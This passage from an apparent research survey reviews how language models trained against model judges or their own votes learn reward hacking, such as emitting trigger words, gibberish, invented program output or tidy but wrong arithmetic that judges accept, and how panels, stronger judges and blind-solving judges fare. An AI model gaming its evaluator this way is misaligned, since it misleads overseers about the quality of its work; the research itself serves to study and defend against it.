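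Other rewards derived from a model's own outputs behave similarly. Some, for instance, reward the model for being confident rather than for agreeing with itself. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* and found that accuracy rose and then fell with every one. The timing of the fall varied between methods and depended more on the model's initial state than on engineering choices. In their analysis, all of these rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences, which improves the model if its confidence tends to go with correctness and makes it worse otherwise.

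### What a second model changes

The obvious remedy is to take the vote away from the learner. In Co-RL, two models answer the same questions, and each earns a reward for matching the *other* model's majority answer. They share no weights, and neither needs to be stronger than the other. In the one-prompt analysis, the direction in which model A moves then depends only on whether model B is usually right:

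$$\dot{p}_A = q(p_A)\,\phi(p_B), \qquad \dot{p}_B = q(p_B)\,\phi(p_A)$$

The dots denote rates of change. The factor $q$ is always positive and sets the speed. The sign of $\phi$ is positive when the other model is right more than half the time and negative when it is right less than half the time.

Suppose two models train on each other's labels, and A is right 90% of the time and B 20%. Training raises B's accuracy and lowers A's until one of them crosses 50%, after which both move in the same direction. With three samples each, B's accuracy initially rises nearly four times as fast as A's falls. A's samples mostly agree with one another, so B's bad labels give it little to learn from, whereas B's samples often disagree and A's labels are nearly always right. Yang and colleagues prove that both models converge on the right answer if their starting accuracies sum to more than 1, and on the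 wrong answer if they sum to less.

In one example, model A has a 0.9 probability of answering correctly on half of the questions and model B has 0.2, and these are swapped on the other half. Each model is therefore right 55% of the time on average. If they train alone, each reaches 100% on the half it usually gets right and 0% on the other half, ending at 50% overall. If they train together, their probabilities of being right add up to 1.1 out of a possible 2 on every question, and both models end at 100%.

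This example favours pairing. With starting accuracies of 0.6 and 0.3, model A would have reached the right answer alone, but with its partner, both end up wrong. If every combination of starting accuracies were equally common, the average final accuracy would be one half with or without a partner. Pairing helps when one model is very accurate on a question that the other gets only somewhat wrong, and when this happens more often than the reverse.

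The theorem also simplifies training by considering one prompt in isolation, with an odd number of samples, very small updates, equal learning rates, and samples that are independent between the two models. It leaves out two common safeguards against large updates. It again treats all wrong answers as the same, which makes it too pessimistic here, because a partner's error does harm only when the learner is inclined to make the same error. If B's majority answer is 12 and A's wrong samples are all 20, none of A's samples match the label or earn a reward, so A learns nothing from the mistake.

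Researchers can measure how often two models share an error before any training. On 500 MATH problems, two separate attempts by Qwen2.5-7B gave the same wrong answer 5.2% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which different companies built on different data, gave the same wrong answer 1.8% of the time. Exactly one of these two models was right on 29.4% of the problems, compared with 19.0% for the two Qwen2.5-7B attempts. Pairing models from different developers doesn't always reduce shared errors, however. Qwen2.5-3B gave the same wrong answer as MiniCPM3-4B, a model from another developer, exactly as often as it repeated its own.

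The training results mostly follow this pattern. Across four models, the average score was 47.9% with TTRL and 49.8% when each model trained with a partner from another family and one of the two saw reworded questions. The gain over TTRL tended to be larger when the partners agreed less at the end of training. Some of the runs with partners also beat training on the correct answers, but that comparison is not very informative because the runs on correct answers had neither a partner nor reworded questions.

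Training two models takes twice as much compute as training one, so Yang and colleagues matched the compute for TTRL by training both models of a pair separately. The partnered models still scored higher, though the gains were uneven. On three mathematics tests, Llama-3.2-3B scored 59.9% after training with a partner and 49.8% after training alone. Its stronger partner, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 65.9% after training with Llama and 65.6% alone.

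A weaker model can be a better source of rewards than the learner itself, provided that it makes different mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.9% on the seven tests when its rewards came from its own votes. It reached 57.4% when it trained alongside the much weaker Qwen2.5-3B, and 58.2% alongside Llama-3.1-8B, which is also weaker. With Qwen2.5-3B as a one-way source of rewards, it reached 55.8%.

Tan and colleagues get part of this benefit without a second model family. They train two copies of one model on different portions of the data, pool their votes, and reduce the reward when the vote is close. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 25.7% on six sets of competition problems before this training. It reached 33.0% when the reward came from its own majority vote, 37.5% with the pooled method and 38.9% with the correct answers. When the reward came from a language model's verdicts instead of votes, accuracy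 fell to 13.4%, although these rewards were less tightly coupled to the learner than the votes were.

### Why wrong labels can still give a good update

The account so far leaves out how prompts affect one another during training. Each training step adds up the changes computed from a whole batch of prompts and applies the sum to weights that all prompts share. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that in batches of 64 to 128 prompts, less than 1% of the change in a prompt's output came from that prompt's own samples. The rest came from the other prompts in the batch.

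A wrong label therefore has very little influence on its own question. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 of the prompts that Wilson and colleagues analysed had a wrong majority answer. The one-prompt theory predicts that training makes the right answer less likely on all 76. They calculated that the update would instead make it more likely on 82% of them, because what the model learned from the other prompts outweighed the wrong label.

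The combined effect of the errors in a batch depends on their *error coherence*, the extent to which errors from different prompts push the weights in the same direction. If a hundred wrong labels each push the weights by one unit in unrelated directions, the total push is only about ten units, because most of it cancels. If all hundred push in the same direction, the total is a hundred units.

To make this precise, Wilson and colleagues compare the majority-vote update with the *gold* update, the one that the same samples would produce if the true answers set the rewards. They split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it. The first part only makes the step longer or shorter. The size of the second part relative to the gold update is the misdirection, $R_\perp$, and it obeys

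$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here $B$ is the number of prompts in the batch, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of them with a wrong label. A prompt's gold gradient is the gradient it would produce under true rewards. The typical size of one prompt's error is $s_e$, and the typical size of its gold gradient is $s_g$. The coherence of the errors, $\rho_e$, is their average cosine between pairs of prompts, and $\rho_g$ is the same measure for the gold gradients. A coherence of 0 means the directions are unrelated, and 1 means they are the same.

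Take a batch of 250 prompts with 30% wrong labels, errors as large as the gold gradients, and $\rho_g = 0.02$, which is about what Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated, $\rho_e = 0$ and

$$R_\perp = \sqrt{\frac{0.3}{1+249\times 0.02}} \approx 0.22$$

With ten times as many prompts, the misdirection falls to 0.08. If the errors instead share a direction, with $\rho_e = 0.1$, the misdirection is 0.65 with 250 prompts and 0.67 with 2,500. Whether or not the errors are related, 30% of the labels are wrong, but a larger batch reduces the misdirection only when the errors are unrelated.

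The errors from majority vote had nearly unrelated effects on the model's weights. The researchers stored a compressed record of how each sample would change the weights, then used it to compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same samples. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between gold gradients, which come from rewarding correct answers, was 0.022 for prompts where the majority was right and 0.007 for prompts where it was wrong. Between majority-vote errors, it was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. On all five models tested, the expected majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the gold update, to within measurement error.

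They also replaced the vote with other flawed rewards, all computed on the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One set of rewards had random errors. Another had the same share of errors but followed the same rule for every prompt, withholding the reward from the longest right answers and giving it to the shortest wrong ones. In the table, a cosine of 1 means the expected update points in the gold direction. Because the values are estimates, they can slightly exceed 1.

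| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Error coherence (× 1,000) | Cosine with gold update |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards, flipped at random | 9.8% | 0.8 | 1.003 |
| True rewards, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.2 | 1.011 |
| True rewards, flipped at random | 30.8% | 0.2 | 1.036 |
| True rewards, flipped by a shared rule | 9.7% | 48.3 | 0.773 |
| True rewards, flipped by a shared rule | 20.4% | 42.8 | 0.287 |
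| True rewards, flipped by a shared rule | 31.4% | 42.0 | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.3 | 0.997 |
| Learned reward model | not defined | 54.3 | 0.982 |
| Length of the response | not defined | 14.2 | −0.415 |

Random errors in almost a third of the rewards left the update's direction intact. Errors that followed the shared rule seriously distorted it when they affected 10% of the rewards, and at 31% they turned the update slightly against the gold direction.

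Of the entries in the table, the learned reward model is most like the judges in most feedback loops. Its update was close to the gold update, with a cosine of 0.982, but the gap was larger than measurement error could explain. The part of its update at right angles to the gold update was about a fifth as large as the part along it. That is small for one step, but the reward model applies the same preferences at every step, so these deviations may well add up. Coherence alone does not determine how far errors misdirect an update. The reward model's errors were at least as coherent as those of the shared rule but misdirected the update far less, presumably because they were smaller or lay partly along the gold direction.

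These comparisons leave out prompts on which every sample was wrong or every sample was right, because true rewards give no signal there. This omission favours majority vote, which often does give a signal on such prompts and can only reward a wrong answer when every sample is wrong. For Qwen3-4B-Base, 92 of the 256 prompts in the batch were of these two kinds. When Wilson and colleagues put them back, the *expected* update still pointed in the gold direction to within error, but the misdirection in that actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

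### One prompt and one step, or a batch and a long run

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The theorem in Co-RL covers a prompt whose answers change only through training on its own samples. When a model trains on a large batch of varied problems, its accuracy on a question it gets right 40% of the time need not fall to zero, because what it learns from other problems can raise that accuracy above one half. Wilson and colleagues observed this on problems outside the training set. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in MATH-500 and right on 68. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, 13 of the 66 wrong majorities (20%) had become right, compared with about 7% expected from chance variation in the samples. Only 3 of the 68 right majorities had become wrong.

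But two updates that point in nearly the same direction can still produce different models when training repeats them many times. After the same 20 steps, the accuracy of a single answer on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with majority vote and by 26.2 with true answers. The gap was wider for the most common answer among 64 samples, whose accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority vote and to 84.5% with true answers. Majority vote had mainly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer it already gave most often across many attempts, much as He and colleagues describe.

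The errors from different steps were also slightly correlated, so the accumulated error grew slightly faster than it would have if they were unrelated. Over nine steps of training, the average cosine between the errors of two steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold updates. Nine steps are far too few to show where this leads. The full run lasted only 26 steps, and Wilson and colleagues did not analyse the phase after step 15, when the model's outputs became sharply more random. Their results do not contradict the late collapse that Yang and colleagues saw, because the analysis stops before one would expect it.

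The kind of training problem probably matters as much as the length of the run. A model that misunderstands how to take a remainder will make the same mistake on thousands of arithmetic problems, and those errors should push the weights in the same direction. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, majority vote delivered about 31% of the gain from true answers on arithmetic, and about 55% on more varied competition problems. Errors pushing in the same direction would explain the difference, though nobody has measured this effect in those runs.

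A learner that answers "0" to every problem is an extreme case of a shared error. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a learner always agrees with itself and so always earns the majority-vote reward. It doesn't need a different error for each prompt, because the same habit earns the reward on all of them.

He and colleagues report that training on a small set of problems avoids collapse even when the model's initial majority answer is wrong on every one of them. The one-prompt theory suggests an explanation. The model soon settles on one wrong answer to each problem, and training on a problem stops once all the answers in its group agree. Those wrong answers become fixed but seem to do little harm elsewhere. Collapse on larger sets would then come from an error that many problems share rather than from many separate errors. This remains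 a conjecture until someone tracks error coherence through a run that collapses.

A stronger judge makes fewer errors, which lowers $\varepsilon$ in the formula. If the errors share a direction, halving their number in large batches also halves the misdirection. But the judge with fewer errors is not always the better choice, because one that is wrong 10% of the time by a consistent rule can misdirect training more than one that is wrong 30% of the time at random. A single judge that grades every answer is likely to make consistent errors, such as accepting answers that merely look right.

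## How training finds the wrong answers a judge accepts

Training changes which wrong answers a judge sees, and so changes the share it accepts. Suppose a learner writes eight answers to a question, of which one is right, one is wrong but convincing, and six are obviously wrong. If the judge accepts the first two, GRPO reinforces both equally. In later rounds, more of the wrong answers are convincing, so the same judge accepts a larger share of them. The learner doesn't have to intend to deceive, because the update strengthens whatever was rewarded. A convincing habit may even spread faster than the ability to solve the problems, because a single habit, such as answering "0" to everything, can earn a reward on all of them.

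Researchers studied this effect as reward over-optimisation before language models became common judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human opinion and trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences. They then optimised answers to score well with the small models. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. When they simply picked the best of $n$ answers, the large model's score followed

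$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved the output from what the model would normally write (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since fitted a new law with a 70-billion-parameter model in the role of human opinion.

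### Errors that a learner can reproduce

Not every error in a judge leads to this outcome. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted different errors in an otherwise perfect judge and trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the judge flipped some rewards at random, the models learned more slowly but reached a similar final accuracy. When the judge accepted any answer that contained a certain word, the result depended on the word.

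When the trigger word was "Certainly", the learner opened with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Its accuracy stopped at 64.3%, because once every answer earned a reward, the reward no longer separated good answers from bad ones. When the word was "python", the learner wrote a short program and invented its output. For the sum above, it gave about −33 instead of 79.637. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty judges, reports that accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct judge. A low false-positive rate at the start did not prevent this, because a judge's error does not show up until answers contain the trigger. The damage depended on how often the learner already used the word and how much reward the word added. A word that earned the false reward only half the time did no such harm.

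Judges with no planted errors can fail in the same way. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a small model as judge. The judge was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the learner's answer matched it. Fine-tuning the judge made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 steps of the learner's training, the rewards the judge gave rose sharply while the true quality of the answers fell. The learner had begun to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish, and the judge accepted them.

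The same judge without fine-tuning caused no such collapse, although it accepted 23.6% of meaningless symbols in a direct test, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suspect that their learner was not strong enough to discover the weakness. In another case in the survey, a set of incomplete software tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, yet accuracy on other problems hardly changed and the false rewards did not grow over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the learner can find and reproduce the error. They caution that the evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

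### Higher acceptance without higher accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied errors that look like ordinary attempts, which are harder to notice than a brace submitted as an answer. The task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Qwen3-4B answered each training question four times and then judged its own answers without seeing a solution. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over the ones it had rejected. Neither the learner nor the judge saw the answer key, which Zhou used only to measure the results.

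The learner also had to reply in a short fixed format, with its longer reasoning switched off. This kept its accuracy at about one in five on problems it could mostly solve when allowed to reason, so training had many wrong answers to act on.

The judge accepted 71.6% of the learner's answers to 1,319 test questions before training and an average of 93.8% after it, over three runs. The learner's accuracy was 20.9% before training and 20.2% after. The judge therefore accepted about 1,237 of the trained learner's answers, of which at most about 266 were right.

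The starting figure shows how a judge can approve so many answers when few are right. Let $a$ be the learner's accuracy, $t$ the judge's true-positive rate and $f$ its false-positive rate. The acceptance rate $p$ is

$$p = at + (1-a)f$$

With $a = 0.209$, $t = 0.964$ and $f = 0.651$, right answers contribute 0.201 and wrong answers 0.515, for a total of 0.716. The judge recognised nearly every right answer, but most of what it accepted was wrong. Subtracting the accuracy gives the *judge–truth gap*:

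$$p - a = (1-a)f - a(1-t)$$

The first term counts wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers it rejects. Because $f$ cannot exceed 1 and the second term is never negative, the gap is at most $1-a$. Here the gap started at 0.507, and its maximum was 0.791.

Zhou calls this ceiling a falsifiable bound, but for the current accuracy it must hold, since no judge can accept more than 100% of answers. The more informative result is that training widened the gap to 0.735, about 92% of the maximum possible. In the run with the most detailed figures, the false-positive rate rose from 65.1% to 90.6%, while the true-positive rate stayed at about 96%. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than before, which is evidence against the simple explanation that the learner had exploited a bias in the judge toward long answers. These answers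 were tidily laid out but contained wrong arithmetic.

### What the controls support

Zhou repeated the training with rewards from the answer key to check that the judge's rewards had caused the change. The gap then moved by less than one percentage point, and accuracy rose by about three points. In the same comparison, rewards from the judge raised acceptance by 14 points and left accuracy flat, so preference training alone evidently did not cause the change.

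The gap was much smaller where the learner was usually right. With reasoning switched on, the learner solved 83.6% of a related set of problems before training, and the gap after training was 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy was 89.3% and the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct. But a small gap is weak evidence of a good judge, since in the reasoning experiment the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, and the gap stayed small because the learner gave few wrong answers.

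This makes the learner's accuracy a useful warning sign, perhaps more useful than a test of the judge. Zhou proposes ranking settings by the product of the judge's initial false-positive rate and the learner's error rate, $f(1-a)$. The product separates high-risk settings from low-risk ones fairly well, but less well among four sizes of Qwen3 tested on a smaller sample. The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest product of the four because its judge was the strictest at the start, accepting 44% of wrong answers. Yet after training, its gap was the second largest, at 62 points, and its judge accepted 93% of wrong answers.

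Training does not always find the judge's errors. In five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both learner and judge, acceptance started at 65% and rose to between 81% and 86% in three runs, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, acceptance ended at 60% and 64%. The runs differed only in their random seed, so chance in sampling presumably decided whether the learner came across wrong answers that the judge would accept. The three affected runs also produced longer output, which the Qwen experiments did not, so the form of the convincing error varied between models. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B in both roles, where the judge accepted only 13% of the learner's wrong answers at the start.

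All of these models are far smaller than today's strongest, each round of training used only 128 grade-school questions, and the low accuracy was artificial. In one experiment without artificially low accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B used its normal reasoning to write programs for recent coding problems, then judged them itself. About 30% passed the hidden tests, and the judge's acceptance rate was 27.5 percentage points higher. The judge was therefore accepting wrong programs, but this was measured before any training, and Zhou did not train a learner on code. It is still unknown whether a large model trained on hard problems would follow the same course. If it does, the problem could arise on any task that the learner mostly gets wrong, however capable it is at other tasks.

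### Why other judges accept the same errors

Zhou gave the same answers to several other models that had played no part in the training. If the learner had only found quirks of its own judge, a judge from another company should have caught the errors. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each model accepted in one of the three runs. The last two rows are for a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma that accepts an answer only if all three do. The figures for independent errors are the product of the three judges' individual acceptance rates.

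| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the learner's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Panel of three | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| Panel, if the judges erred independently | 23.9% | 47.2% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after the training. The panel did hardly better than Llama alone. The run in the table was the mildest of the three, and across all three the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

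A simple model accounts for this. Suppose half of the learner's wrong answers are convincing and half are clumsy, and each judge accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the clumsy ones. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. A panel of three unanimously accepts 73% of the convincing ones and almost none of the clumsy ones, or 36.5% overall, compared with 12.5% if the judges' errors were unrelated. If training raises the convincing share to 90%, the panel unanimously accepts 66% of wrong answers, even though the judges haven't changed. Zhou proves more generally that majority voting, unanimity and every other rule in which an extra vote to accept never hurts an answer have the same weakness, as long as all the judges respond to one shared signal of plausibility.

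The last two rows of the table fit the model but also qualify it. After training, the three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, modestly more than the roughly 497 expected if their errors had been independent. The panel failed mostly because each judge now accepted so many wrong answers on its own. Before training, shared errors mattered more, and the panel accepted nearly twice as many wrong answers as independent judges would have.

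The judges may share a reliance on the absence of visible flaws. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models make errors that judges catch, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tend to carry an early mistake consistently through an otherwise well-structured solution, which judges accept more often. Training against a judge would push a learner toward these consistent errors if the judge rewards them but not errors with visible flaws.

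Judges also share errors on material that nobody has optimised to fool them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label how one sentence relates to another and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. From the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the errors of two judges, the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

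$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. People disagree about many of the items, so some of these "errors" are matters of opinion. The agreement between models is still striking, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more of it among more accurate models and among those from the same developer.

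Adding more judges in sequence brings diminishing returns for a related reason. Han (2026) points out in a theoretical analysis, *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, that the wrong answers reaching the second judge are the ones that fooled the first, and these are the most likely to fool the second as well. Suppose half of all answers are right, the judges accept every right answer, and one in ten wrong answers fools every judge of a certain kind. Then at most 91% of the accepted answers will be correct, however many of these judges are used.

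Using other judges for the reward did not solve the problem either. When Zhou trained a Qwen learner against the Llama judge, the gap still reached about 40 points. Training against all three judges at once raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. A 14-billion-parameter judge that was not used for the reward also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%. Training against several judges pushes the learner toward errors that judges in general accept.

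### A judge that has to answer first

The ordinary judge's instructions already told it to solve the problem independently. Zhou also tried a more forceful version, which told the judge to work out the solution before scoring and to reject when uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained learner's wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the learner's, and could accept only if the two matched. The judge could see the learner's answer throughout.

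The test covered only 128 questions, so 1.2% is about one answer. In a stricter variant, the judge solved each problem without seeing the learner's answer. On all 1,319 questions, it accepted 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones, nearly the same result as before.

The reason is easy to state. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by arriving at that same wrong answer itself. If $s$ is the judge's own accuracy on the questions that the learner got wrong, then

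$$f \le 1 - s$$

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of these problems, so a judge working independently should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The actual rate of 71.9% is about ten times that, which suggests that the judge relied on the answer it was shown instead of solving the problem as instructed. The new procedure also removes the judge's discretion, since the verdict now depends on whether two numbers are equal. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved problems blind was a different model and could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write 256, so some of the improvement there may come from the extra room to reason.

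In three training runs with Qwen3-4B that used the blind procedure as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. On the same questions, the ordinary judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. However, the learner's accuracy did not improve with the blind procedure.

The method also depends on a judge that can do the task. A judge that solves 30% of the problems has a ceiling of 70% on its false positives, which offers little protection, and it will reject most right answers because they differ from its own. Zhou saw this limit on programming problems. Committing to a solution first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, and it reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge only from 38 to 23 points. The method is therefore most reliable where the judge could also write answers for the learner to be trained to imitate, as GPT-4 did in the work by Sharma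 and colleagues.

The other requirement is an answer that the judge can match against its own. Correct solutions to a word problem give the same number, but two good essays, proofs or programs may have little in common. A judge that writes its own essay first can't grade another by matching the text, so it has to judge which differences matter. Some judges score against a rubric or reason at length before their verdict to make that judgment more reliable, with mixed success.

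### The same effect without training

*Best-of-N selection*, in which a model writes several answers and the judge picks one, optimises against the judge without changing the model's weights. In Zhou's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and picked from those it accepted. The gap between its acceptance rate and the hidden-test pass rate rose from 20 points with a single program to 59 points with 16, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. With 16 attempts, there is nearly always one that the judge accepts. Selection can improve the result only on problems with both right and wrong attempts, and there may have been few of those. The judge's instructions also mattered a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B accepted too few programs under a strict prompt and far too many of the same programs under a lenient one.

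Selection by a judge often helps. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested it on open-ended tasks with larger judges, of about 20 and 30 billion parameters. The judge's choice scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer when there were four answers to choose from, and 17.2 points higher when there were 40. The scores came from a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, which belongs to the same family as one of the two judges, so part of the gain could reflect preferences those two models share. Even so, the steady rise up to 40 answers is strong evidence that selection by a judge can help.

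The two results could lie on different parts of one curve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the true quality of selected answers has at most one peak as selection becomes stronger. It also shows cases where quality rises and then collapses while the judge's score keeps rising. The peak may lie beyond 40 answers with a good judge, but may come after only a few with a poor one. The judge's scores cannot show whether a system has passed the peak, because they rise both before and after it.

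Repeated revision is another way to optimise without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit 23 college application essays over five rounds, acting as both author and judge. The judge gave comments and a score out of ten, and the author rewrote the essay in response. The judge's scores rose well above those of human graders, who saw no lasting improvement and marked the essays down in the last round. The effect was milder with GPT-4, whose later drafts the graders rated higher.

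The inflation had a different source there. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay without the preceding conversation gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge and the human graders also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier exchange. The history that the judge shared with the author had apparently inflated its scores, so Pan and colleagues could expose the problem by asking the same model again in a new conversation. That check would not have worked for the arithmetic answers, because the judges that accepted them had already seen each one on its own.

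## What a stronger judge prevents and what it does not

Most of the judges that learners fooled in these experiments were small models, so an obvious remedy is a stronger judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training copies of one learner, Qwen2.5-7B, with judges of different strength. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. The learner answered open-ended questions in medicine and science, each with its own rubric of criteria such as listing at least three symptoms.

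The reward is the usual weighted sum over the criteria, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with $g_k = 1$ if the judge finds that criterion $k$ holds and 0 if it does not:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and an answer earns credit for avoiding them. In the training data, every weight was positive, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met.

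The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A panel of three even stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the learner's answers with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

### Wrong credits under a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the learner's answers every 25 training steps. They looked for criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the one before, because these new credits reflect what training is adding. The *exploitation rate* is the share of new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

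$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w_k N_k J_k}{\sum w_k N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the credit is new, $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and each is 0 otherwise. The sums run over all questions and criteria. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A credit that only two of the three panel members reject does not count as wrong.

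| Subject | Training judge | Verdicts matching the panel's majority before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The medical learner still improved at first when trained with the weak judge. The panel's score for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the score the weak judge gave it kept rising. With the strong judge, the judge's and panel's scores stayed close throughout.

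Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians. The learner started at 21.4%. With the weak judge, it reached 29.3% at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450.

The strong and weak judges made the same kinds of mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues used other models to sort 53,447 wrong credits and found three kinds, each about a third of the total. The judges gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated an implied claim as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge produced about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Because the errors are consistent, a model can exploit them on many questions with one habit, such as mentioning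 every relevant topic without saying anything precise about it.

All of this takes the panel's verdicts as the standard, so it matters how well they match human ones. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. Each grader's score, out of 100, averages how well it identified met criteria and how well it identified unmet ones. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

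The strong training judge therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did. When the panel rejects a credit the judge gave, the judge may be wrong, or equally good graders may disagree, so the exploitation rates of 15–28% probably include both errors and ordinary disagreement. The rise under the weak judge is harder to dismiss as disagreement because the HealthBench score also fell late in training, although that score also came from a model, GPT-4.1. Each setting had only one training run, so chance could account for some of the difference between judges.

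Consulting three expensive models at every checkpoint is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper sign that training should stop. They had the learner write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how probable the same learner found each answer with and without the rubric. Their signal is the average of

$$\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

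where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The signal is normally negative and approaches zero as the learner comes to write unprompted what it would write with the rubric in front of it.

In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so with the weak judge it did not indicate that training should stop earlier. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the signal's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the judge's peak.

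### The judge's ability and its lead over the learner

Those medical runs also included learners with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel scored these larger learners higher, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Since a learner more than four times as large as the original exploited the weak judge no more than the original did, the judge's own ability may matter more than the gap in ability between judge and learner.

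Wang (2026) compared these two explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using 12 pairs of small models on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems that Zhou used. The judges saw each problem and the learner's solution but not the correct answer, and answered yes or no without writing out any reasoning. Wang set each threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers at the start. The table shows a learner with 0.5 billion parameters that solved 33% of the test problems before training.

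| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Learner's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.9% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.5% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.1% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 91% | 11% |
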